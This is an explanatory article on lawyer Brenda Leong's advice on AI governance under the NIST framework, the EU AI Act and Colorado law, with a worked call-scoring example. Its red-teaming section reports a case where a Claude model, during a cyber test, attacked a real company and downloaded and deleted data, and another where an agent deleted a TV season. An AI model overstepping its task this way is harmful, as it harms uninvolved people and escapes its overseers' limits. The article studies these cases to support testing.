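# Brenda Leong on complying with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the EU AI Act and state and city AI laws

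## Who Brenda Leong is and why Leong starts from risk, not from the law

Brenda Leong is an American lawyer who advises companies on how to govern the artificial intelligence they build, buy or use. Leong directs the AI Division of ZwillGen, a technology and privacy law firm based in Washington, D.C. The advice deals mainly with a voluntary framework from a US federal agency, the European Union's AI Act, Colorado's AI Act, and a New York City law on hiring software. In Leong's view, a company should work out what could go wrong with a system and how bad it would be before turning to any of these rules, and should treat the statutes as one part of the answer.

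Leong served in the US Air Force, earned a law degree from George Mason University in 2014, and became senior counsel and director of AI and ethics at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data privacy, according to ZwillGen's biography, *Brenda Leong*. Leong then worked at Luminos.Law, a small firm of lawyers and data scientists formerly called BNH.AI, and became its managing partner. The team completed its move to ZwillGen on 31 December 2024, Andrews reports in *ZwillGen acquires AI law firm Luminos.Law*, and ZwillGen (2025) announced the move on 8 January. Andrews also calls Leong a co-founder of Luminos.Law, but the ZwillGen biography does not. Leong trains candidates for the AI Governance Professional certificate of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) and sits on the advisory board of its AI center.

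### The four regimes

The AI Risk Management Framework, or NIST AI RMF, comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Congress ordered it in 2020, and NIST released version 1.0 in January 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes it as voluntary and open to organizations of any size in any sector. The framework has four functions. "Govern" covers a company's policies and responsibilities across all its AI. "Map", "measure" and "manage" apply to a particular system, and roughly mean working out its context and possible harms, testing for them, and acting on the results.

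In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. NIST has since posted a notice that it is working on a revised version, but it had not released one by early December 2026, so companies still use version 1.0. NIST has published additions to the framework, and its *AI Risk Management Framework* lists a 2024 supplement on generative AI and an April 2026 concept note on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The framework is now on a NIST page titled *Super intelligence* (2017). On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order does not change the legal definitions.

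The EU AI Act is a binding regulation that has been in force since August 2024. It applies to providers (roughly, companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name) and deployers (those that use a system in their work), including some companies outside Europe whose systems or results reach the EU. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, meaning those in categories the Act defines.

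Colorado's 2024 AI Act takes a similar approach. As passed, it put duties on developers and deployers of AI systems that play a substantial part in consequential decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home.

New York City's Local Law 144 is much narrower. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. They must get an independent bias audit, which tests whether the tool's results differ between demographic groups.

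### The argument

By 2025, clients were asking Leong's division, in one form or another, why they should do anything about a system that isn't "high risk" under the EU or Colorado law. Leong and Jey Kumarasamy answered the question in September 2025 in *Responsible AI governance shouldn't start — much less end — at legal compliance*, which the IAPP published and ZwillGen reprinted in full. Kumarasamy is a lawyer with a degree in mathematics and computer science who made the same move from Luminos.Law as Leong.

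Leong starts from risk partly because the risk-based approach came before the laws. Companies were building predictive models into their operations before any legislature had passed an AI law, and they needed a way to tell which models they could safely use. Lawyers, data scientists and academics began to develop one. Some of them worked on a grant with NIST, which led to the AI RMF. Singapore and the International Organization for Standardization produced their own risk-based documents. The EU and Colorado statutes came later and adopted the same approach, so a client who treats the statutes as the whole subject misses the foundation they were built on.

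Next comes a definition:

risk = likelihood of an identified harm × severity of that harm

Legal consequences are one part of a risk's severity, along with lost customers, bad decisions, disrupted operations and public embarrassment. Even when there are no legal consequences, the others still count toward the risk. Suppose a retailer's chatbot holds 50,000 conversations a month, and in one of every 1,000 it promises a refund that the retailer doesn't offer. That makes 50 false promises. If each costs $150 to honor or dispute, the retailer loses $7,500 a month, even if no AI statute applies.

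Leong and Kumarasamy say that statutes list high-risk uses because a statute needs a defined scope. Legislators define that scope around the uses that regulators mean to prioritize for enforcement. Regulators have not prioritized the uses left off the list, but nobody has certified those uses as harmless.

Employment discrimination law, consumer protection, privacy rules, product liability and advertising regulation all apply to a company's AI, the authors write, whether or not they mention AI. Before there were AI laws, they write, the first conversation with a client was about how the regulations the client already faced applied now that it was using AI. Miriam Vogel, who heads the nonprofit EqualAI and has no part in ZwillGen's business, takes a similar view. In Tech Brew's *This AI safety leader says it’s a mistake to think of AI as unregulated* (2025), Vogel predicts that many court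 cases will shape how the law treats AI.

The argument combines two claims. The first, that laws other than the AI statutes also apply to AI, is close to indisputable. A client who accepts it is still doing legal compliance, but with more laws to check. The second is that AI systems can pose risks that no law covers, so a company should test a system even where no rule applies to it. This claim needs more support, and most of that support has to come from the examples.

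### Coaching tools and chatbots

Leong and Kumarasamy say that software that gives employees feedback or coaching may not trigger AI or employment laws, because it may play no direct part in decisions to promote or dismiss anyone. But it still shapes evaluations and opportunities, and employees will watch it for unfair or unreliable results. The authors make a related point about tools that score customer sentiment or the quality of service calls. These scores can influence pay and staffing, so errors in them make the company lose trust and lead it to poor decisions.

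The coaching example works better in the United States than in Europe. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance, which could easily include a coaching tool. A company that took the example as reassurance about its EU duties would be mistaken. The authors hedge ("may not necessarily") but don't warn about this.

Customer-facing chatbots are a clearer example. Most are unlikely to count as high-risk under AI laws, yet a chatbot that produces toxic text will frustrate customers and end up in viral screenshots. False statements about its own company, or disparaging ones about a competitor, can bring regulatory scrutiny and lawsuits. Something similar had already happened to Air Canada, whose chatbot told a grieving customer about a bereavement discount that did not exist. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for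 its own actions, but a tribunal rejected that in February 2024 and held the airline accountable, as Weaver (2025) recounts in *The accountability paradox*, on the blog of WRITER, a company that sells AI agents. The tribunal applied existing law on negligent misstatements and awarded a few hundred Canadian dollars. The embarrassment was much larger than the award, which is the authors' point about severity.

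Putting numbers on either half of the formula takes more than one profession. In June 2025 Leong joined Kevin Werbach on the podcast *The Road to Accountable AI*. According to the show's summary, *Brenda Leong* (2025), Leong said that a meaningful AI audit requires lawyers and data scientists to collaborate deeply, because legal systems have not kept up with the speed and complexity of the technology. With the coaching tool, for example, a data scientist can measure how often it underrates people on the night shift, but a lawyer has to decide which groups to compare and whether underrating them is unlawful. Leong's view is persuasive on its merits, though it also matches how Leong's own firm is staffed.

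### Budgets, enforcement and self-interest

A company with forty AI systems and two people to look after them will find all this expensive. Leong and Kumarasamy acknowledge that no business could feasibly give every system the full set of tests, oversight and documents. They propose that companies sort systems into three tiers by risk and spend more on the riskier ones. They also suggest making the case to executives in terms of cost, since prevention would save money otherwise lost to delay, errors and repairs.

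Leong gave a better reply to Andrews in January 2025. A company that already knows what AI it uses, how it works and what protections it needs can adapt its policies to each new law, whether that is the EU AI Act, a state law or a rule on biometrics. Doing the groundwork only once saves work for a company that operates in several places, especially when legislators keep changing the rules.

The budget objection is still partly valid. Sorting systems by risk costs money too, because someone has to examine a system before anyone knows it is low-risk, and even the lowest tier calls for basic tests and a written record. The authors give no figures for what a governance program costs or for what incidents cost companies that lack one. They also don't say what a company should drop when it can afford only its statutory duties. Leong acknowledges in a ZwillGen product announcement that the assessment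 and documentation required by current legislation make compliance challenging. A small company isn't foolish to meet its legal deadlines first and get to its chatbot later.

Nobody fines a company for ignoring the NIST AI RMF, but the authors' text supports an indirect reason to follow it, because older laws do have enforcers and a company that has tested its systems is less likely to face them. That reason has grown stronger since they wrote, as officials have begun to attach consequences to this kind of work. Under the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, substantial compliance with the NIST framework can support a defense to liability, as Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* explains. The Texas attorney general enforces that law, with penalties from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance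 Act*. The OCC (2026), the federal agency that supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for reviewing AI in ordinary business, including customer service. An examiner may therefore review a national bank's chatbot even if no AI statute classes it as high-risk.

These answers are partial. The Texas defense helps only a company facing a claim under the Texas law, and the OCC has no authority over retailers. A business outside regulated industries can still decide for itself whether to test a tool that looks harmless.

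The authors also sell what they recommend. ZwillGen launched the AI Division to do red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses) and audits, and the article recommends red teaming and independent review for the systems that a company rates as most risky. Two months before the article appeared, ZwillGen (2025) and the software company Luminos.AI launched a product that automates AI risk assessments and testing. The article mentions that the founders of Leong's former firm worked on the NIST grant. One of them, Andrew Burt, now runs Luminos.AI, and Red Clover Advisors' *AI governance at scale* describes him as a co-author of the framework.

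None of this makes the argument wrong, and the authors do send readers to frameworks that a company can apply with its own staff, including NIST's, which is free. But it is a reason to ask for evidence, and the article has little. The authors say they see such systems "every day with clients", but an AI law firm's clients are not a fair sample of companies. The article doesn't name any incidents or say how many cases the authors have seen. It also omits the Air Canada ruling, which would have supported their argument.

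One difficulty with starting from risk is deciding whose risk counts. Leong and Kumarasamy describe the NIST framework and similar ones as ways for companies to assess the risk "to themselves", while NIST describes managing risks to individuals, organizations and society. The two descriptions can lead to different decisions. If a coaching tool holds back a few dozen employees who never find out why, they are harmed considerably, but the company may lose almost nothing. Leong and Kumarasamy do want companies to check for unfair outcomes, including ones that civil rights law doesn't cover. But their reasons are operational and reputational, and these are weakest where the people harmed are least likely to notice. They also hold that risk tolerance is subjective and that each company sets its own, so a company that decides to tolerate a great deal of risk breaks none of their rules. Legislators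 list high-risk uses partly so that companies can't make that decision themselves. Leong and Kumarasamy accept this when they say that the new laws add to governance and do not replace it.

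## Building an internal AI governance program

Leong and Kumarasamy's 2025 article includes a procedure that a company can run on any AI system. They describe most steps in only a sentence or two and don't apply the procedure to a specific case, but one of their examples, software that scores customer-service calls, is a good candidate.

In a hypothetical example, an insurer has 250 employees who each answer about 400 calls a month, or 100,000 in all. Supervisors who check calls by hand usually review fewer than 5% of them, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026). So the insurer buys a tool that transcribes every call and flags those it rates as mishandled. Each flag counts against the employee's monthly bonus.

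### Rating the system

The first step is to define the use: whom the system affects, which decisions it influences, and what the worst outcome might be. Here it affects employees and, less directly, customers. It influences bonuses and probably promotions, since managers will see the scores. The worst outcome might be that the tool gives one group of employees low scores for calls they handled well, and nobody notices for months, until somebody compares pay slips. By then the insurer may face resignations and a discrimination claim.

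The company then assigns the system to a tier:

| Tier | Tests | Controls and records |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic functional tests | A document stating the intended use and limits |
| Medium | Performance tests, targeted fairness checks | Monitoring, a plan for switching back |
| High | Extensive validation and red teaming before launch, regular tests afterwards | Human involvement in decisions, continuous monitoring, an incident response plan, independent review |

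Leong and Kumarasamy give no cut-offs between the tiers, and their formula for risk doesn't supply any, because each company sets its own tolerance. The tool's flags cost people money, so the insurer should rate it high by its own criteria. A medium rating would be easy to defend if the tool only picked out calls for a supervisor to discuss with the employee. Whether a statute also classes the tool as high-risk is a separate question. The team that wants the tool has a reason to rate it low, so someone outside that team should approve the rating.

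### Testing the call scorer

Next the company has to show that the system works and record the evidence. The record the authors describe covers the datasets, test methods, metrics, results by group and known limits, plus any fixes the company has accepted or put off, with its reasons.

For the insurer, experienced supervisors score 2,000 calls without seeing the tool's output. They judge that employees mishandled 200 and handled 1,800 well. The data scientists then run the tool on the same calls at two settings:

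| Illustrative results | Cautious setting | Sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mishandled calls caught, of 200 | 140 | 180 |
| Mishandled calls missed | 60 | 20 |
| Good calls wrongly flagged, of 1,800 | 54 | 180 |
| Share of all flags that are wrong | 28% | 50% |

The sensitive setting catches 40 more mishandled calls but raises 126 more false alarms. Over a full month, the average employee would get 36 undeserved flags instead of about 11.

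Leong and Kumarasamy say that a company facing this kind of trade-off should explain in writing why it accepts the extra false alarms and how it will monitor them. They don't say which way to choose, and the answer depends on what happens when a call is flagged. The insurer loses a chance to win back an unhappy customer when the tool misses a mishandled call, but an employee may lose pay over a false alarm. The insurer could reasonably use the sensitive setting to choose calls for coaching and the less sensitive one for bonuses. The record should include that reasoning and the name of whoever decided.

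The tool may become less accurate after testing if a new product or a change in policy wording changes what customers call about. Data scientists call this drift. The authors want companies to set limits for drift and define what counts as an incident. The insurer has supervisors re-score 300 random calls a month. About 270 of those will be good calls, so at the tested error rate of 3% the tool should wrongly flag about eight. The insurer sets its limit at 5%, or 14 calls. Chance alone would produce 14 or more wrong flags about one month in thirty, so the insurer first checks a larger sample. If that confirms the problem, the insurer stops counting flags toward bonuses until someone fixes it. A single event can also count as an incident, such as an appeal showing that the tool scored one employee on another's calls.

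Next, the insurer should tell employees that software scores their calls, that flags affect their bonuses, and that 28% of flags were wrong in testing. An employee with a flag would learn very little from the tool's overall accuracy of 94% (1,886 of 2,000 calls judged correctly), though the insurer will be tempted to cite it. The authors ask companies to avoid overstated claims and to keep their marketing consistent with the technical facts.

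Then the company compares errors across groups, though in practice it has to do this earlier because the results belong in both the record and the disclosure. Leong and Kumarasamy suggest grouping by geography, length of service, language or device type, and by legally protected classes where that is appropriate and lawful. Suppose 300 of the 1,800 good calls came from a second office, where most employees have a different regional accent. The tool wrongly flagged 18 of those 300 calls (6%) and 36 of the other 1,500 (2.4%), a gap that the overall rate of 3% doesn't show. An employee at the second office would get about 22 undeserved flags a month, compared with about nine for a colleague elsewhere. A statistician would still need to check that the gap is more than chance.

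Gaps like this are plausible. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) describes a test of speech-recognition models on 129 hours of role-played service calls in fourteen English accents. Even models with good average scores recognized some accents much less accurately than others. A call scorer that works from a bad transcript can penalize employees for words they never said.

The scoring can go wrong too. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, who work at the contact-center AI company Observe.AI, had 18 language models judge 3,000 real call transcripts. They then changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the employee's name, and had the models judge the calls again. Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the yes-or-no judgments flipped. Adding information about the employee's past performance flipped the most, up to 16.4%. Instructions to be fair helped only modestly.

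The insurer can copy this method cheaply by swapping names in its own transcripts. It should also re-score some unchanged transcripts, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. Since a flip rate counts changes in both directions, the insurer has to check separately which group the changes disadvantage.

Leong and Kumarasamy also want human review "where appropriate", by someone who is accountable for the result and doesn't just rubber-stamp it. The insurer could require a supervisor to listen to a call before a flag reduces anyone's bonus. Since 28% of flags were wrong in testing, a supervisor who almost never overturns one probably isn't listening, and the insurer can check that in its logs. Even the cautious setting would produce about 9,700 flags a month, and at ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take ten supervisors working full time. The insurer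 will probably have to limit review to flags that would change someone's bonus. Leong and Kumarasamy don't discuss the cost of review.

Finally, every major change calls for a new risk review. The authors mention new models, new data sources and new contexts. At the insurer, the vendor could replace the language model, the tool could start scoring online chats as well, or managers could begin using the scores to choose whom to lay off. The last change is the easiest to miss because the software itself doesn't change.

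### Running a larger program

A bank with hundreds of AI systems needs more structure than this. On 19 February 2026 the US Treasury released a version of the NIST framework for financial companies. The department's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* describes it as scalable for institutions of different sizes. Two weeks later, Blair Robinson and Leong explained how to use the framework in ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026). They describe it as industry-led, with input from more than 100 financial institutions and government agencies. It is voluntary, but they expect it to influence bank examinations, internal audits and contract negotiations.

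The framework keeps NIST's four functions and adds 230 "control objectives", which are specific things for a company to do. One is to write a policy on acceptable uses of AI. Another is to monitor whether vendors comply with their contracts, as Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) notes in a summary of the framework.

A questionnaire first places a company in one of four adoption stages, which determines how many of the 230 objectives it starts with. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) describes the stages. At the "initial" stage, AI plays no part in critical functions. At "minimal", it handles non-critical internal tasks that involve no sensitive data. At "evolving", it drives some outcomes but doesn't make critical business decisions, and at "embedded", it works throughout the company and makes some decisions autonomously. Schneider Downs' *Navigating the Cyber Risk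 Institute's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* lists 21 objectives for the initial stage, 126 for minimal, 193 for evolving and all 230 for embedded.

These stages apply to a whole company, whereas Leong and Kumarasamy's tiers apply to individual systems. The insurer with the call scorer could hardly call itself "minimal", since recordings of insurance calls contain a lot of sensitive data. It would probably count as "evolving" and face 193 objectives because of one tool. Robinson and Leong recommend scoping and prioritizing within the stage and documenting the reasons for any deviation. A company could use the three tiers to scope and prioritize.

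FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* points out another weakness, which is that the questionnaire is subjective, so people in the same company may answer it differently. FTI advises choosing the more advanced stage when in doubt, because a company that underestimates its use of AI may skip controls it needs. Choosing "evolving" over "minimal" adds 67 objectives.

The answers also depend on knowing what AI the company has. Robinson and Leong describe a central inventory that covers systems built in-house, AI components inside purchased products, and "shadow" tools that staff use without approval. They warn that compiling it may be hard, because procurement, IT, the business units and vendor managers all have to cooperate. Shadow tools are the hardest to list. Employees may find ways around technical blocks on outside AI tools, according to the Cyber Risk Institute's *Response to Consultation*,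 a submission to an international financial body from the nonprofit behind the framework. Purchased products can also gain AI features after the sale. The insurer might have got its call scorer through a routine update to phone software it already owned, so there would have been no new purchase to review.

Robinson and Leong list the inventory as the third step, after legal integration and updates to risk management. It makes more sense to start a rough inventory before the questionnaire, because a company can't say how much AI it uses until it has checked.

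Vendor contracts matter because most of the earlier steps depend on information that the vendor holds. Robinson and Leong recommend that companies negotiating AI contracts seek:

- visibility into the vendor's models and data practices
- rights to audit and test
- controls over updates and changes
- coordination when something goes wrong
- a clear division of responsibilities

Robinson and Leong also mention protections against misuse of the company's data, disclosure of the vendor's own suppliers, and termination rights. For the insurer, the most useful term may be notice before the vendor changes the model. Without it, the insurer could rely for months on test results for a model it no longer uses. They stress that a financial company stays accountable for any service it outsources.

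### Records as evidence

Robinson and Leong write that the most common compliance failure is that a company can't show what it decided, who decided it, on what basis, with what testing and under what monitoring. They rank this ahead of technical shortcomings.

They give no figures, cases or source to support the ranking. It may reflect what they see in their practice, but lawyers often meet a company when someone is already asking it for documents and missing records become obvious. That experience would not include a biased tool that nobody has investigated.

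The weaker claim that companies need good records has better support. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* reports that the brokerage regulator FINRA has suggested that firms using generative AI maintain "comprehensive documentation throughout". The Cyber Risk Institute argues that supervisors should look mainly at governance, testing, monitoring and documentation, because financial companies may be unable to show exactly how an advanced model reached a particular output. If the insurer can't explain why its tool flagged a call, it can at least produce the test results, the supervisor's review and the reasons for the setting it chose.

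The Treasury framework's reference guide has five example controls and four examples of evidence for each objective, KPMG reports. That makes 1,150 controls and 920 pieces of evidence across the 230 objectives. Robinson and Leong warn companies against treating these as a checklist, since the examples aren't all necessary and completing them doesn't guarantee that a regulator will be satisfied.

Good records can create a legal risk that neither article addresses. If the insurer documents that the second office gets 2.5 times as many false alarms and then does nothing, an employee's lawyer could use that document against it. This is a reason to give every postponed fix a deadline and a responsible person. Without the record, the employees would still lose their bonuses, and the insurer would be less likely to notice.

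### Red teaming and AI agents

A red team for the call scorer might test whether an employee can raise the score of a bad call by apologizing profusely. The team can do this in an afternoon, testing one transcript at a time.

Testers of generative AI usually type in hostile prompts and check whether the answers are harmful. In Security Magazine's *Why red teaming matters even more* (April 2025), Leong argued that this remains essential but is not enough for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks over many steps using outside tools. An agent can do harm over days through actions that no single session would reveal. Leong's example is a set of agents that runs a manufacturer's supply chain and keeps looking for savings until it breaks rules, damages business relationships or even smuggles goods by accident. Leong called for longer tests around realistic scenarios, run by teams from several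 professions who also watch for users losing control without noticing.

Leong wrote then that true agents were "not really here yet" and that this type of red teaming didn't exist. Both statements are now out of date. IAPP's *So You Thought Your AI Was Governed* (2026), a session description for an October 2026 conference, says people widely describe 2026 as the breakout year for agents. Long tests now exist too. In *OpenART Arena*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built more than 10,000 scenarios with a median of 97 tool uses each, because harm can build up from steps that look harmless on their own.

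In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four cases in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 was told to attack a fictional company and that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. The model found a real company with the same name, recognized that the company was real, and assumed it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Runs in the four cases lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic had not anticipated them in its testing before release.

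This supports Leong's main point, since the trouble came from an assumption the model almost never questioned over a long task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, but Leong had expected agents to move on to new goals that their users might not share. Anthropic's models instead pursued the assigned task too recklessly, which is closer to Leong's supply-chain example. The models also had instructions to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use.

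Accidents also happen in ordinary use, though they are less well documented. An AI agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show's upcoming season (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*).

Anthropic's account also shows why a company should keep complete logs of what its agents do. One of the four cases dated from January 2026, but staff didn't find it until August because an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the set that contained it.

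If the insurer's vendor turned the call scorer into an agent that also books coaching sessions and assigns shifts, that would be a major change under Leong and Kumarasamy's rule and would need a new review. The agent might book coaching for low scorers in quiet hours, so a larger share of their calls would come at busy times, when customers have waited longer and are angrier. Their scores would then fall, and they would get more coaching and smaller bonuses. A tester who checked the bookings one at a time would find nothing wrong. To find the feedback loop, the insurer would have to run the agent through several simulated months and have someone check how pay changed.

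## Working out what the EU AI Act and the Colorado law require

A company that has tested its system still has to find out which statutes apply. For the EU AI Act, it has to determine, in order, whether the product is an AI system, whether it is a general-purpose model or a system built on one, which role the company holds, whether the use is high-risk, and what duties follow. A wrong answer early on carries through to the later ones.

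The European Commission, the EU's executive, offers a free online questionnaire for this, called the Compliance Checker. The Commission's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* page describes the tool as a beta version. Leong and Zach Judge-Raza tried it and described the results in ZwillGen's *The EU’s AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer* (November 2025, updated March 2026). They found that it points users to the right articles of the Act, with short summaries, but gives little help with the questions their clients find hardest.

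A hypothetical company of 30 people licenses a large language model from a big AI developer. It fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on 20,000 past job applications and sells the result to employers in Germany and Spain as a tool that ranks applicants. Fine-tuning another firm's model is one of the cases that Leong and Judge-Raza want the Checker to explain.

### Is it an AI system?

The hiring tool easily meets the Act's definition of an AI system, which is roughly a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

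The Checker splits the definition into five boxes. When one of the authors ticked only three, it classed the system as outside the Act, so a user apparently has to tick all five to be covered. Leong and Judge-Raza accept that the boxes follow the wording of the law, but a user who isn't a lawyer may not know, for example, how much autonomy a system needs to qualify. Cautious users will tick everything and take on duties they may not have, while others will read the boxes narrowly and exempt themselves.

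Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment, so software that stops learning on the day of its release can still qualify. A user who treated adaptiveness as a requirement, as a checklist might suggest, would wrongly exclude many products built on language models. The European Commission has published separate guidelines on the definition and links to them on its *AI Act* page.

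### Is it a general-purpose model or a system built on one?

A model is the trained network, and a system is the product that people use. The Act has one set of duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many tasks, and another for systems. Users of the Checker have to decide for themselves whether they have a model or a system. Leong and Judge-Raza complain that the Checker doesn't direct users to the official guidelines, where the test for a general-purpose model depends on computing power rather than the use case.

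The hiring tool is a system built on a general-purpose model. Whether fine-tuning also made the company the provider of a new model depends on how much computing power it used. Under the rule of thumb in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the company becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴. Fine-tuning on 20,000 applications might take 10²⁰, one ten-thousandth of that, so the duties for the model would stay with the developer that trained it.

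### Which role does the company hold?

The company is the provider of the hiring tool because it developed the tool and sells it under its own name, even though the underlying model came from someone else. The employers that buy the tool are deployers. If the company also uses the tool to rank its own applicants, it is a deployer too.

Leong and Judge-Raza say that where several parties are involved, or one party has several roles, "this is the whole question". The Checker leaves that question to the user. Roles can also change after a sale. A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, for example by setting up an AI office assistant to rank job applicants.

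The EU changed the rules for such cases in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the original provider to give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing, unless the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. Vendors have an incentive to include this restriction in their terms, so a company should read the terms before it repurposes a vendor's system.

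The hiring tool uses the developer's model as a component, so the Act requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. A company that downloads an open general-purpose model therefore appears to need an agreement with a developer it may never have dealt with.

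### Is the use high-risk?

Some uses of AI are illegal whatever precautions a company takes. The Commission's overview lists nine banned practices, including emotion recognition in the workplace. The insurer with the call scorer could violate that ban if its tool inferred employees' moods from their voices.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains two ways a system can be high-risk. The system may be a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. Or its use may be listed in Annex III of the Act. That list includes recruitment, so the hiring tool is high-risk.

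A provider can still conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that converts CVs to a standard format might qualify for this exception. The exception never covers systems that profile people, so it excludes the hiring tool, because ranking applicants involves profiling them. A provider that relies on the exception must document its assessment before selling the system, and authorities can ask to see it. The 2026 amendments kept this duty.

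Leong and Judge-Raza also recommend writing down the reasoning behind uncertain answers about roles and models, even though this duty doesn't apply to them. This is sound advice because such answers can be hard to reconstruct later. In the hiring case, the answer on fine-tuning depended on an estimate of computing power, and in two years probably nobody at the company will remember how they made that estimate.

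The authors hoped that the Checker would soon link to official guidelines with practical examples of high-risk uses. The Act required the Commission to publish these guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission didn't publish the draft until 19 May. It took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The final version had apparently not appeared by early December. The guidelines will not bind courts, but national authorities will probably start from them. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, advises any company whose classification contradicts the guidelines to keep a file explaining its reasoning.

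### What follows, and from when

As the provider of a high-risk system, the company has to manage the tool's risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. It also has to show that the tool is accurate and secure, assess its conformity with the Act, and register it in an EU database. The employers have to follow the company's instructions for using the tool, assign competent people to oversee it, and tell applicants about it.

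Leong and Judge-Raza tell companies to keep the dates in view, but the dates they give are now wrong:

| High-risk systems | Date in the article | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Both dates were correct when the authors wrote. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the rules for listed uses were to apply. The main reason for the amendment was that the technical standards were late. Companies that follow the official standards can presume they comply with the corresponding requirements, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in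 October 2026, according to an updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

Other parts of the Act already apply, including most of the bans, the duties for general-purpose models and the transparency rules. If the company sold a chatbot that answered applicants' questions, it would already have to make sure applicants knew they were talking to a machine. Providers and deployers also have to help their staff learn about AI, though the 2026 amendments removed the duty to ensure that staff know enough about it.

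A grace period also applies if the company lawfully sells its first copy of the hiring tool before the high-risk rules take effect. It can then keep selling the same version without meeting those rules until it significantly changes the design. This won't help a company that redesigns its product every few months, and it rewards companies for not improving old systems.

### What Leong and Judge-Raza make of the official tools

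They think more highly of the Commission's AI Act Explorer, a website for reading the law, which they call "incredibly useful". It puts a one-paragraph summary at the top of each article, lists the relevant recitals (the explanatory notes at the front of the Act) and has the annexes one click away. They write that some unofficial explorers are even more convenient because those sites match recitals to individual paragraphs, link cross-references within the text and show the passage where a search term occurs.

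They propose adding diagrams to the Checker that show who does what in a supply chain, including common difficult cases, and clearer guidance on telling models from systems. They also want a "starter pack" for each result, covering what evidence to gather, which teams to involve and where to find templates. The results now link to articles of the Act without explaining how to comply with them. Some of the pop-up notes do go beyond the legal text, such as one explaining that a company may label lawfully acquired biometric data by protected characteristics to check that the data is diverse enough.

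They advise treating the Checker as a starting review, using the Explorer to look up the articles it identifies, and putting remaining questions to the Commission's helpdesk. They also suggest a more detailed review by in-house or outside counsel, particularly for high-risk tools. ZwillGen sells outside counsel's services, but the hiring case supports the suggestion, since the answer on fine-tuning came from guidelines outside the Checker. Their test was informal. They describe a few paths through the questionnaire without saying how many they tried, and the Commission may have changed it since.

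### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's first AI law also called the systems it covered "high-risk". Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers generally had to run a risk-management program, assess each high-risk system's impact every year, notify people, let them appeal adverse decisions, and tell the attorney general about any discrimination they discovered.

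The Colorado law gave companies a legal reason to use the NIST framework. It named the framework as one of the standards for judging whether a risk-management program was reasonable. It also offered a defense to companies that found a violation themselves, for example through red teaming or an internal review, and fixed it, if they otherwise followed the NIST framework or a recognized equivalent.

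No company used that defense. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the act was to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April while a lawsuit was pending. Businesses had criticized the act's broad risk-management and impact-assessment duties, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

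### The 2026 replacement

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date in *A view from DC* (2026).

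Colorado's legislature dropped the "high-risk" category, the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments. The new law covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, home, finances, insurance, health care or essential public services. To materially influence a decision, the technology's output has to be more than a minimal factor and has to affect the outcome.

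The insurer's call scorer would probably qualify if the insurer has employees in Colorado, because its flags affect their pay. The law has special rules for insurers, but these don't extend to how insurers treat their own staff. The insurer would have to:

- post a clear notice that it uses such a tool
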